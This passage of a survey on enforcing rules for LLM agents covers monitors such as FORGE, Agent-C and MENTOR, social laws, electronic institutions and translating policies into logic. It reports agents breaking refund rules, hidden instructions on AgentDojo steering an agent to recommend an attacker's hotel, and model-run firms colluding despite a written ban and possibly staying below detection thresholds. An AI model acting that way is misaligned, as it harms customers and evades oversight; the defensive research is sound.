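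The airline result is good evidence that blocking a call can help an agent finish its task. In the task-model combinations where FORGE blocked at least one call, the success rate rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. Where it blocked nothing, the rate was 84.8% both with and without FORGE. The benchmark probably undercounts policy violations because it doesn't check the whole policy. In 17 of the 1,368 retail runs without FORGE, the agent looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of those runs still got full marks.

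MALADE is the closest test to the refund rule. Each approval counted only for the agent session that had obtained it, so one agent couldn't rely on another's. Without FORGE, the agents read drug labels without asking for approval. With FORGE, they tried to do this 40 times, and after each refusal they obtained approval and continued. However, the refusal message included an instruction to keep asking until they succeeded, so the test shows that agents can follow an approval procedure, but not that the approvals were careful.

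On AgentDojo, FORGE was much more disruptive. Adding it to a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results lowered the success rate on ordinary tasks by 21 percentage points. An older policy, taken from a system called FIDES, forbids any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content. It lowered the success rate far more, to 33.2%, while 0.6% of attacks succeeded. These losses arise because FORGE's graph assumes that a model's output may depend on everything in its context, so one untrusted document taints every later action.

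The policy in the table checks where individual values came from, so an agent that has read an untrusted document can still send an email if the recipient's address came from the user's request. Agents completed nearly twice as many tasks under this policy as under the FIDES policy, with about the same security. Most of the attacks that AgentDojo counted as successes were attempts that FORGE had blocked. In the other 10, out of 4,745 attacked runs, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which FORGE didn't check because it wasn't a tool call.

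The difference between the two benchmarks probably comes from what an agent can do after a refusal. In the airline tests, 76% of runs with a blocked call still succeeded, because the agent could look up the missing information or ask for confirmation. In AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, only 24% of such runs did. An agent can't undo having read an untrusted document. The refund company's agent can obtain a missing approval, so the company can expect its approval rule to reduce task success much less than a general defence against hidden instructions would.

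### Checking calls as the model writes them

FORGE permits or refuses a call after the agent has proposed it in full. Agent-C, the system presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), checks the call while the model is writing it. It enforces rules about the order of calls, such as "verify the customer before reading an order", and about the current state of the company's records.

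One of their examples is a rule that a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. A simulated customer who had paid by card demanded the money on a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send it there, although the rule was in its prompt. Agent-C attaches this condition to the refund tool:

```
state(payment_method_same(order_id, payment)) == true
  || contains(payment, "gift_card")
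```

The first line looks up the original payment method in the company's records, and "||" means "or". With this condition in force, the agent refused the PayPal refund and passed the case to a person. The second line only tests whether the payment's name contains "gift_card", so the condition would also allow a refund to a stranger's gift card unless the refund tool or another rule checks whose card it is.

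With a model whose weights are public, Agent-C works like this:

1. The model writes the name of a tool and then its arguments one at a time. Agent-C checks that each argument has the right type, and if not, deletes that argument and has the model write it again.
2. Once the call is complete, Agent-C looks up the records that the rules mention and adds the call to the list of earlier calls.
3. The Z3 solver checks whether the agent could still finish the session without breaking a rule.
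4. If so, the call runs. If not, or if Z3 can't decide, Agent-C deletes the text back to the start of the call and the model tries again. After a fixed number of failures, it records an error for the model to read.

Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal all the probabilities this method needs. With those models, Agent-C discards the whole call and sends the prompt again. This enforces the rules equally well but wastes more tokens (the pieces of text a model writes). On retail tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, resending the prompt wasted about 257 tokens per run, compared with 18 for the first method. The agent also completed fewer tasks, 36.5% compared with 42.1%.

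Kamath and colleagues prove that if the calls so far comply, they will still comply after Agent-C releases another. Calls comply if the session can still end without a violation, so a rule that requires a later action may not yet be satisfied. If the agent tries to stop before taking that action, Agent-C marks the session as ended in error, but it can't make the agent act. The method also assumes that no other process changes the company's records in the meantime. That may be true for a single agent, but it wouldn't be for the refund team, because the approver can withdraw an approval while the payer's model is still writing. The company would have to add the lock described earlier.

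The tests used the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Each arrow goes from the agent without a guardrail to the agent with Agent-C:

| Model and tasks | Runs that followed the rules | Runs that followed the rules and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
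| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

In 17 further retail tasks, the simulated customer tried to make the agent do something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful action in 29.4% of them without a guardrail and in none with Agent-C.

Agent-C should score 100% by design, since it releases only calls that pass its rules. The score shows that the software works as intended, but it is little evidence that the rules capture the airline's policy. The last column is more informative. Qwen3-32B completed about twice as many tasks without breaking a rule, so being made to try again evidently helped it. On the airline tasks, 30% of Claude's runs had broken a rule without Agent-C, but the share of successful runs rose by only 1.5 points with it. Agent-C seems mostly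 to have turned runs that broke a rule into runs that followed the rules but failed the task, which is still an improvement for a company that would otherwise have issued the wrong refunds.

The delay was larger than FORGE's. With Qwen3-32B, the average ordinary task took 480 seconds instead of 333, or 44% longer. DynaGuard, a guardrail that uses a second language model as a judge, took 494 seconds, and on retail tasks only 77.1% of its runs followed the rules.

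### Letting a solver judge each planned call

*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) also uses Z3, but checks calls after the agent has planned them. An expert, with help from a language model, writes the policy as SMT constraints and lists the facts needed to check each tool's calls. When the agent plans a call, a second language model reads the conversation and fills in those facts. Z3 then checks whether the facts, the policy and the statement "this call is permitted" can all be true together. If they can't, the software blocks the call.

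For an unapproved refund, the conflict would be:

```
amount = 800
approved = false
permitted and amount > 500  →  approved
permitted
```

Z3 can return an unsatisfiable core, a set of conditions that can't all be true at once. Here the core is these four lines, and it leaves out the customer's name, the date and all other facts in the query. The software sends the core to the agent as the reason for the refusal, and the agent gets up to three attempts at a new plan. Because the solver produces the core, nobody has to write a separate error message for every rule.

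The weak point is the second language model. If it records "looks fine to me" in a chat as an approval, Z3 will allow the payment. Z3 can also treat an approval as given if the tool's list omits that fact, because it checks only whether the call can comply. FORGE avoids this where it takes approvals from logged events, although some of its airline rules also depend on interpreting what the customer said.

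Winston and colleagues tested the checker on the airline section of τ²-bench, which has 50 tasks, 13 tools and a 1,242-word policy. GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer, and GPT-4o filled in the facts. The share of database-changing calls that were invalid fell from about half without the checker to 29% with it. The agent also made fewer correct changes, but overall task success improved slightly. Results were more consistent with the checker. When the test required success in four runs instead of one, the success rate fell by 26%, compared with 40% without the checker. The researchers don't report how much delay the checker added.

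The remaining error rate of 29% and Agent-C's perfect score measure different things. Winston and colleagues appear to have compared calls with the ones each task expected, so some calls counted as invalid may have been mistakes that the policy allowed. The result still shows that much can go wrong when a sound solver depends on incomplete rules and on facts supplied by a language model.

Another option is to turn each rule into ordinary code before the agents start work. *interwhen* (2026) has a language model write a small function for the rule about refund destinations. The function takes the order, the payment source and the proposed destination, and runs before the tool that cancels an order. In a stricter version, the model writes the check in Lean and a proof that the check matches a formal specification. The proof rules out programming errors in the check, but a person still has to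 confirm that the specification matches the written policy.

### Naming the next step

Agents that receive only refusals can repeat the same blocked call until they run out of attempts. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a monitor that also provides a permitted next step. It translates a company's written procedure into temporal logic and SMT constraints, then builds a graph in which the agent chooses the calls and the environment determines their results. At each point in the graph, a program marks which calls would make a violation unavoidable and which would bring the agent closer to finishing.

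At the refund company, paying $800 at the start would be unsafe, and asking the approver would count as progress. MENTOR would refuse the payment and return the approval request as a suggested call. It can also block a call that breaks no rule by itself. Suppose each refund needs a confirmation to the customer, and nobody may send messages about a closed request. If the payer tries to close the request before sending the confirmation, MENTOR will block the call, because the payer could then no longer finish within the rules.

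MENTOR also rejects the agent's "done" signal while a duty remains open, up to a limit on the number of calls. This partly enforces the confirmation rule, which a monitor can't enforce by blocking alone. The agent can't forget the confirmation and stop, but it could still ignore every reminder until it reaches the limit.

The advice can go in the text of the tool's result, or it can be delivered by changing the probabilities of the model's next tokens, so that the model can't write the name of an unsafe tool and is more likely to write the name of a useful one. Stronger models did better with the text. Llama 3.1, a much weaker model, sometimes failed to act on the text and gained more from the changed probabilities.

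The main tests used four sets of office and customer-service procedures from a benchmark called MANTRA. Scores are the share of tasks in which all five runs succeeded. With text advice, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 62% to 77% on the operations tasks and from 34% to 61% on tasks adapted from τ²-bench's airline domain. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved less, and its rise from 23% to 26% on the retail tasks was within the margin of error. The comparison with other guardrails also favors guidance. On the operations tasks, the open model Gemma 4 scored 51% with no guardrail, 28% with DynaGuard and 72% with MENTOR. Anand and colleagues attribute the other guardrails' weaker results largely to agents repeating blocked calls.

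Anand and colleagues describe the added delay as negligible. But MENTOR relies on a language model to interpret task descriptions and free-text results, a weakness it shares with Winston and colleagues' checker. It also needs a strong model to translate the procedure, and compliance dropped when they used weaker ones. They say it isn't suitable for agents that have to converse with people, because it checks only tool calls. The refund company could use it for the payer, which works from requests and approvals, but not for a reader that answers customers.

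## Rules for groups of agents

Suppose the refund company adds a second payer agent. A customer asks for $600 back on order 17, and the reader files two requests of $300 because the goods came in two parcels. Each payer takes one request, and its monitor allows the refund without approval because $300 is below the $500 limit. The company has now refunded $600 on one order without approval, although each monitor applied the limit correctly to the payment it checked.

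A running total for each order is the obvious repair, but it fails if both monitors read the total before either payment reaches the record:

```
monitor 1 reads the total for order 17:   $0
monitor 2 reads the total for order 17:   $0
payer 1 sends $300                        0 + 300 is within 500
payer 2 sends $300                        0 + 300 is within 500
actual total for order 17:                $600
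```

Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, argue more generally that a group can misbehave even if each agent behaves well. For example, two self-driving cars may interpret "slow down due to road conditions" differently, and two planning agents may reach a different plan depending on which proposes first. In the ten kinds of application that Hu and colleagues reviewed, agents coordinated mainly through their prompts, and none of the systems had safeguards against attack. The paper's remedy is largely a research agenda, but the older field of multi-agent systems has some more concrete remedies.

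### Social laws

A social law restricts what agents may do so that they can pursue their own tasks without getting in each other's way. A designer chooses the law before the agents start work. Shoham and Tennenholtz developed the idea for mobile robots in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995). For example, if every robot keeps to the right, two can pass in a corridor without negotiating.

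The refund company could prevent split refunds with either of these laws:

- Each payer may send at most $250 per order without approval. Two payers then can't exceed $500 between them.
- Payer 1 handles even-numbered orders and payer 2 handles odd-numbered ones. Each payer's monitor keeps the totals for its own orders.

Neither law requires the payers to consult each other. But the $250 limit sends a single $300 refund to the approver even though company policy doesn't require it, and the limit stops working if the company adds a third payer. Dividing the orders blocks no legitimate refund, though customers with even-numbered orders have to wait if payer 1 breaks down. *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) proposes minimality and simplicity as criteria for choosing between laws that all work. A minimal law restricts the agents as little as possible,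 which here favours dividing the orders.

All this assumes that the agents obey. According to *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026), unconditional obedience has been a basic assumption of the field since Shoham and Tennenholtz's work, and relaxing it is still an urgent problem. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* objected in the 1990s that an agent may do better by breaking a law if everyone else obeys it. Tennenholtz (1998) accepted that some laws might be irrational for agents built by different designers, and then studied the stability of social laws.

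The refund company owns both payers, so it doesn't face a rival designer. But it can't be sure that a language model told to leave odd-numbered orders alone will do so. It could instead give payer 1 a credential that the payment service accepts only for even-numbered orders. The payment service would then enforce the rule that the social law supplies.

Groups of language-model agents can also develop shared conventions without central direction, as they did in experiments described by Bădică and colleagues. In those experiments, a small minority that consistently pushed for a different convention could then convert the whole group, once the minority was large enough. The refund agents could similarly get into the habit of splitting large claims because small ones go through faster.

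*Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (2026) deals with social laws in environments where chance affects what happens.

### Electronic institutions

A social law restricts individual actions. An electronic institution organises the whole interaction, much as an auction house decides who may bid, when, and in what form. Its designer defines roles, scenes (the stages of the interaction) and the messages that each role may send in each scene. For the refund company, the design might be:

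| Scene | Roles | Permitted messages | When the scene ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Customer, reader | Claim, question, answer | The reader files one total for the order |
| Decision | Reader, approver | Total, approve, refuse | The approver decides, or the total is $500 or less |
| Payment | One payer | Pay the filed total | The payment service confirms the payment |

If each order can enter the payment scene only once, with one payer, the split refund can't happen. A remark such as "looks fine to me" has no effect in the decision scene because it isn't one of the permitted messages.

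Researchers built software for this in the early 2000s. *Institutional AI* (2026), which proposes a similar framework for language-model agents, describes two of the tools, ISLANDER and AMELI. Designers used ISLANDER to draw the roles, rules and protocols. AMELI carried the agents' messages at run time and applied sanctions for violations. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) points out that AMELI worked independently of the agents' internals. The approach therefore suits language models, whose internals are hard to inspect.

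But an institution of this kind can check a message's type more easily than its meaning. A claim sent in the right scene by the right role can still contain a hidden instruction to the reader. The designer also has to foresee the possible scenes, and a customer's request to exchange half an order and donate the rest of the money to charity may not fit any of them.

### Preventing violations or punishing them

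An institution can apply a rule through regimentation or enforcement. Regimentation makes violations impossible, as when payment software refuses an unapproved $800 refund. Enforcement detects and punishes violations, as when a weekly audit leads to the suspension of any payer that sent such a refund.

Regimentation suits the refund rule because software can check it quickly and the company may not be able to recover the money. But it also blocks exceptions that the rule's author forgot. If a warehouse fire destroys 40 expensive orders while the approver is offline, none of those customers gets a refund, however clear the case. Under enforcement, a payer could refund them at once and the company could review the payments later. Enforcement can also deal with rules that no single action breaks, such as a rule against favouring customers who complain loudly, which an auditor can check only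 by comparing many refunds.

Some rules can't be fully regimented. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) points out that if a rule concerns a physical state, software can refuse a command that would violate it but can't rule out a violation. A building's software may refuse to turn up the heating, for instance, but a heat wave can still make the room too hot. Similarly, the refund company could block any payment that would take its refund account below $10,000, but a bank charge might still do so.

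*Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (Johnson, 2026) describes an example of regimentation. Agents subscribe to topics in a shared knowledge base, and the software notifies them of new entries. Some entries carry restrictions, such as a ban on use for marketing. In a test with 1,000 entries and 50 simulated agents, the software sent 158 notifications without enforcing the restrictions, and 78 of them broke a rule. When it enforced the restrictions, it sent only the 80 permitted notifications.

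The perfect score mainly confirms that the program applies its rules correctly. The software does not verify the purpose that each agent declares, so a marketing agent that declares itself "scientific" can receive material it should not have. The formula also has a gap, because it withholds these entries from agents that declare the purpose "marketing" but not from those that declare "mixed", which presumably includes some marketing. Regimentation reproduces a gap like this every time the rule is applied, and nobody looks for violations because the system supposedly makes them impossible.

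Enforcement depends on someone noticing the violation. An experimental paper by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), also called *Institutional AI*, describes detection as a persistent technical bottleneck in open systems, where a monitor sees only part of what happens. Neither payer's log shows anything wrong with order 17 on its own, so an auditor has to combine the two to find the $600. This works only if both payers recorded the order number. If one of them recorded a case number instead, someone has to know which order the case belongs to.

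The auditor must also decide whom to punish. Each payer sent an acceptable $300, and the reader had an innocent reason for filing two requests. Suspending any of them would do little good, because the fault is in how the company set up its checks.

A company that neither prevents nor punishes violations has to rely on the agents themselves. *Where Reliability Lives* cites GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a limited resource. GovSim scores the outcomes but doesn't enforce them, and the outcomes collapse when the agents run on weaker models.

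### One decision-maker for shared state

In Sterling's architecture, Agentic Redux, agents can't change the system's shared state. They can only propose changes to a component called the meta-agent. Despite its name, the meta-agent is not a language model but ordinary code that runs through a list of invariants. Each round works as follows:

1. The system chooses an agent and shows it the part of the current state that its role needs.
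2. The agent proposes an action.
3. The meta-agent works out what the whole state would be after the action.
4. It checks that new state against each invariant in turn.
5. If every invariant holds, the new state takes effect. If one fails, the meta-agent rejects the proposal or passes it to a person, and the state stays as it was.

Sterling's two agents with a shared budget of $100,000 show how this works. Agent A wants to spend $45,000 and agent B wants to spend $60,000. Database researchers call the overspending that could result write skew. Agentic Redux prevents it by handling the proposals one at a time, even if they arrive together:

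| Proposal | Total if accepted | Verdict | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spends $45,000 | $45,000 | Approved | $45,000 |
| B spends $60,000 | $105,000 | Rejected | $45,000 |

If B's proposal comes first, B gets its $60,000 and the meta-agent rejects A's proposal. Spending stays within the budget in both cases, but the outcome depends on the order of the proposals and not on which purchase matters more.

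The refund company could use the invariant "the total refunded on an order is at most $500, or an approval covers it". The first $300 refund on order 17 would go through. The second would bring the total to $600, so the meta-agent would refuse it or refer it to a person.

Not every rule requires coordination between agents. Under Sterling's test, a set of invariants requires coordination if two actions can each satisfy the invariants separately but break them together. The refund limit requires coordination because two refunds can each stay within the limit but exceed it together. Separate monitors are enough to enforce the rule that a refund must go back to the original payment method, because two refunds that each follow this rule can't break it together. One of Sterling's own examples is a limit on how many reports of security flaws a software maintainer receives in a given period. Several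 agents could each send a reasonable number of reports and still overwhelm the maintainer together.

Sterling proves two main theorems about the architecture. The first is that if the starting state satisfies every invariant, so does every state the system can reach. This holds for any proposals in any order, including proposals that result from hallucination or an attack. The proof is by induction. The starting state satisfies the invariants by assumption, and the state changes only when the meta-agent approves a proposal, which it does only after checking that the resulting state would satisfy them too. A language model wrote about 90% of the formal appendix, and Sterling corrected errors in earlier drafts, but this proof is short enough for a reader to check.

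According to the second theorem, each of the meta-agent's decisions adds exactly one entry to a log. Nothing else writes to the log, and entries never change. Each entry contains the proposed action, the time and the verdict. For a refusal or referral, it also includes the invariant that failed and the reason. An auditor can therefore review every decision in order.

These guarantees have several conditions:

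- **The invariants must express the real policy.** If the company writes $5,000 where it meant $500, the system will faithfully enforce the wrong limit.
- **Every change must go through the meta-agent.** A payer that has the bank password can still pay a customer directly.
- **The recorded state must match the world.** The first theorem covers faulty code for updating the state, but only in a limited sense. If that code records a $300 refund as $30, the recorded total will satisfy the invariant while the real total breaks it. The log likewise shows that the meta-agent approved a payment, not that the bank made it.
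- **People must respect the invariants too.** Sterling allows a human supervisor to override them. The first theorem then holds only if each of the supervisor's decisions preserves the invariants.

The proof for the version with a supervisor also assumes that all activity stops while the supervisor decides. Sterling finds this realistic for a medical decision about a patient, where everyone waits for the doctor anyway. At the refund company, one doubtful claim would hold up all the others. The company could run a separate copy of the system for each order, but it would then need another way to enforce a rule about the total refunded per day.

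Neither theorem guarantees that any work gets done. A meta-agent that rejected every refund would satisfy both, and Sterling leaves such liveness questions to a later paper. The formal model also has no way for agents to message each other, so they can influence each other only through approved changes to the state. That would stop the reader from sending a payer a note that says "this refund is already approved", but agent teams that rely on free conversation would have to be redesigned.

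Sterling developed the architecture for medical billing and has published working code. Engineers at the payments company CashApp independently came up with a very similar design for financial compliance, which is some evidence that the approach is practical.

### Merging agents' disagreements

A company may ask several agents to read the same evidence, hoping they will catch each other's mistakes. It must then combine their answers into one record before anyone acts. Shan and colleagues show that changing how the answers are combined can change whether the action is safe, even when the agents, their answers and the policy stay the same.

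They test it on software vulnerabilities. Three agents, running on the models Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, read a security advisory and fill in five fields. One field is exploit maturity, which measures how far anyone has got in turning the flaw into a working attack. In one case, two agents enter "confirmed" and the third enters "unknown".

A majority vote records the value "confirmed", so the record looks complete and the policy calls for an immediate patch. Shan and colleagues instead propose a merging rule that keeps a value only if all three agents agree and otherwise writes "conflicting". Their completion-aware gate then tries every possible value for that field. The policy calls for an immediate patch, an urgent patch or only monitoring, depending on the value, so the gate abstains. Abstaining is correct here because the researchers built the case with conflicting evidence on this field.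 If every value had led to the same action, the gate would have allowed it despite the disagreement, just as it allows a $200 refund whose approval is unknown.

Shan and colleagues compared ways of merging answers, using 36 recorded sets. The gate should have abstained on 12 sets and acted on the other 24. A false authorisation is an action on one of the 12, and coverage is the share of the 24 on which the gate acted.

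| How the answers were merged | False authorisations | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Use only Qwen's answers | 3 of 12 | 0.792 |
| Majority vote on each field | 1 of 12 | 0.833 |
| Write "conflicting" unless all agree | 0 of 12 | 0.708 |
| Keep the answers that arrive last | 2 to 4 of 12 | 0.792 to 0.917 |
| Let a definite value override "unknown" | 6 of 12 | 0.875 |

The test had only 36 cases. The majority vote and the cautious rule differed by one case in false authorisations, the one described above, and by three in coverage. Neither difference is statistically significant. The majority vote gave the correct response in 30 cases, compared with 29 for the cautious rule.

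The cautious rule's result of zero also follows partly from the study's design. The researchers used the same policy to decide when the gate should abstain and to run the gate. They also prove that if one merging rule leaves open every possibility that another does, the gate can never authorise an action under the first that it would refuse under the second. This is because extra possibilities can only add to the list of actions the policy might call for, and the gate acts only if the list has one entry. The cautious rule leaves open at least as many possibilities as any other rule in the table, so it was bound to have the lowest coverage.

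The last two rows cover rules that a programmer could easily write without thinking of them as safety decisions. The first keeps the latest answers, so safety depends on which agent finishes last. In 7 of the 12 cases that called for abstention, at least one order of arrival led to a false authorisation, but no case went wrong in every order. The second lets a definite value override "unknown", which removes the dependence on timing but produced the most false authorisations.

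None of these rules helps if all three agents make the same mistake. The cautious rule also needs someone to handle the abstentions. It left 7 of the 24 answerable cases undecided, compared with 4 under the majority vote.

A separate experiment with 24 protein engineering cases shows what the formal parts contributed. When the agents had to choose from the ontology's fixed vocabulary, their records agreed with the reference record on 98.9% of fields, compared with 77.2% when they wrote freely. An ordinary dictionary stored the facts as well as the ontology did. Choosing the right action depended mainly on having the policy. A language model chose correctly in 24.2% of runs without the policy and in every run with the complete policy in its prompt. Code that executed the policy was also always right. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that code applies a policy more accurately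 than a model does in such simple cases, although code would still be cheaper and more predictable.

### Fines for collusion

A pattern of choices can harm other people even when each choice is acceptable by itself. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied one such pattern, collusion between firms, and tested whether sanctions could reduce it.

The study simulated a Cournot market, an economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, could each make the same two products. They saw each other's past output but couldn't exchange messages. If each firm concentrates on a different product, both can charge customers more. In an earlier experiment of this kind, one firm often made about 80 units of a product while the other made 5.

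A standard measure of this is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares. It is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for an equal split, about 0.89 for 80 units against 5, and 1 for a monopoly. A firm may have a good reason to specialise, such as lower costs, so the researchers compared each result with the level expected if the firms competed independently. They then graded collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

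The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules about competition. In the second, their prompts contained a written ban on collusion and market division, but nobody enforced it. In the third, an institution monitored the market:

1. After each round, a program compared the public figures with fixed thresholds. It looked for concentration, specialisation, simultaneous changes in output and unusually similar output.
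2. If it found enough evidence, a second program moved the firm along a ladder from "active" to "warning", "fined" and "suspended".
3. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm could produce nothing for several rounds.
4. Each firm's prompt showed its own status, the other firm's status and how to regain good standing.

The idea is to make collusion unprofitable, so the firms needn't care about the rule for its own sake. If p is the probability that collusion leads to a sanction, S the expected cost of that sanction and Δπ the extra profit from colluding, the condition is:

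```
p × S ≥ Δπ
```

For example, if collusion brings in an extra $300 and leads to a sanction half the time, the sanction must cost at least $600.

The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both in matching pairs and in mixed ones, with 90 runs per condition:

| | No rules | Written ban | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
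| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The institution lowered the average grade for all six pairings, but the written ban did not reliably lower it. Two GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with the ban (average grade 3.60) than without it (2.93). Their prompts also told them to maximise long-run profit, so they had a reason to ignore a ban that carried no penalty.

To achieve this result, the institution took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The firms were not deterred at the start, and many changed their behavior only after they had paid fines.

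The measure of success also overlaps with the behaviour that the institution punished. The detector looked for concentration and specialisation, and the collusion grade is calculated from the same two quantities. The notices also advised firms to diversify. The experiment therefore shows that the firms responded to the fines, but it is weaker evidence that customers were better off. The lower profits are not clear evidence of a benefit to customers, because they reflect the fines as well as any increase in competition. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds.

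The experiment provides only limited evidence about formal logic. The institution's rules are explicit, since a public file lists every status, every permitted move between statuses and every penalty, and the software can make only the moves in that file. This makes each fine predictable and lets an auditor trace it to a rule. But the detector uses numerical thresholds, and no program proves anything about the market. The institution also differed from the written ban by adding monitoring, fines and regular notices all at once. To find out whether the formal rules mattered, someone would have to compare the institution with a less formal judge, such as a person or another language model, that imposes equally large fines.

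A more capable model might also have behaved differently without any institution. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) compares the gains from new rules with the gains from stronger agents. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not make that comparison, and they used small, fast models that are now about a year old.

Fines worked on these firms because their prompts told them to pursue profit. The refund company's payer has no profit to lose, so a fine would probably have little effect on it. If an audit found that a payer had been splitting refunds, the company would do better to lower that payer's limit, or to require approval for all its payments until someone had fixed the cause.

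## Translating written policies into logic

The refund company's policy is one sentence, but "over $500" could apply to each payment, to all refunds on one order, or to all refunds to one customer. If the payer proposes to pay x dollars, the three readings are:

```
per payment:   x > 500                                    →  approved
per order:     x + earlier refunds on the order > 500     →  approved
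per customer:  x + earlier refunds to the customer > 500  →  approved
```

Suppose x is $300, and the customer has already received $300:

| Where the earlier $300 went | Per payment | Per order | Per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same order | Pay | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| A different order | Pay | Pay | Needs approval |

A monitor could enforce any of these formulas perfectly, but the policy's wording doesn't show which one the company meant. The per-customer reading also needs a time period, which the policy doesn't mention. Without one, a customer who has received $500 in refunds over ten years would need approval for a $5 refund.

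A careful human translator might notice the problem and ask about it, but a language model may pick a reading without asking. Companies are still interested in autoformalisation, the automatic translation of text into formal logic or code, because real policies can contain hundreds of rules and few people can write them in logic. However, a mistake in the translation undermines every guarantee that depends on it.

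### From document to formulas

Most translation systems use some version of these steps:

1. A program or language model splits the document into separate requirements.
2. A language model maps the words to formal terms, for example "refund" to the class Payout.
3. It writes a formula for each requirement.
4. A program checks the syntax and looks for contradictions.
5. The developers test the rules on cases with known answers.
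6. A person reviews the rules and approves or corrects them.

Meaning can get lost in the first step. A sentence such as "This does not apply to recalled products" means little by itself. Long sentences are also hard to translate. *PolicyKG* (2026) describes a system that translates institutional policies into SHACL, a language for constraints on structured data. The system failed to produce a formula for 92 of 443 rules. More than 70% of these were long or compound sentences, and none needed a more expressive logic.

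In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026), the language model only fills in a template for each sentence of the source text. The template records who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under what condition. Ordinary code then turns it into a formal access policy. The researchers tested this on 714 sentences from software requirements for health records, course registration and academic conferences. When they forced the model's output to fit the template, every output could be converted, compared with 95.5% when they didn't. The share of rules that exactly matched a human annotator's version barely changed, at 44.5% and 44.1%.

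Exact matching is a harsh test because two people can write the same rule differently. When Habib and colleagues instead judged whether each output expressed its sentence's meaning, 95.7% passed, including some with minor flaws.

The formal language can also lose part of the meaning. Habib and colleagues' template cannot express quantities, so it couldn't represent the $500 limit. Their enforcement software cannot check conditions either, and the simplest export turns "students may register until Friday" into "students may register". That export gave too much access for 98 of 715 permissions. They recommend a stricter export that denies conditional permissions and leaves those cases to the application.

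### Coverage and faithfulness

A language model translating a policy into logic can leave out a clause, invent a rule, or get a condition wrong. Palumbo and colleagues, whose monitor FORGE accepts policies translated from English, stress that the translation has no formal guarantee. They check it for *coverage* (every relevant requirement in the document has at least one formal rule) and *faithfulness* (every formal rule has a requirement in the document that justifies it).

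Suppose the refund policy also requires a receipt for every cash refund. If the model writes no rule about receipts, the translation lacks coverage. If it adds a rule that customers must show identification, which the document never mentions, the translation is unfaithful. A rule that requires approval only above $5,000 would pass a crude coverage check because the approval requirement has a rule, so the faithfulness check has to catch the wrong number.

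Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a tool that reports on both properties. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a "fidelity report" that breaks the source document into numbered statements and links them to the rules and variables they support. The report gives a coverage score and an accuracy score, each from 0 to 1, and subject experts can use it without knowing formal logic. AWS also tells customers to test the policy with generated scenarios and with sample questions and answers. The links between statements and rules probably help a reviewer more than the scores do. If a policy has 50 requirements and only the rule about large refunds is missing, a coverage score based on a simple count would still be 0.98.

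### Translating back into prose

A manager who can't read Datalog can still compare an English version of a rule with the policy sentence it came from. Habib and colleagues automate this comparison, using a program to translate each formal rule into an English sentence and a language model to check whether the source sentence states that rule.

The test of the method used 120 correct rules, each deliberately made too broad, for example by granting access to a patient's whole record where the original sentence mentioned only an identifier. Tests of the policy's structure caught 9.2% of these errors, because the altered rules were still well formed. The comparison in English caught 90.8% and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of correct permissions.

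In the system's real output, 31 of the 714 sentences had serious errors. The full set of checks flagged 75 sentences for human review, including 26 of those 31. In 18 of these errors, the model had missed a permission or duty and recorded only that one thing contained another. Translating back can't reveal a rule that was never recorded, so the researchers added simple checks for sentences with words such as "must" or "may" that produced no permission or duty. Three of the five errors that escaped review were rules that had lost a condition, which is worrying for a guardrail because "the payer may send large refunds after approval" would become "the payer may send large refunds".

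In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) translate a rule into logic, translate the result back into English, and translate that English into logic again. An SMT solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a language model diagnoses which step went wrong and repairs it.

They tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. Before any repair, the two formulas agreed for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. In the best arrangement, GPT-5.2 did the translation and repair while Claude located the faults, and agreement rose to 91% for traffic and 95% for wildlife.

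Agreement doesn't prove that the translation is right. Suppose the model drops the word "prior" from the refund rule:

```
original sentence:    a refund over $500 needs prior approval
first formula:        LargePayment → Approved
translated back:      a large refund needs approval
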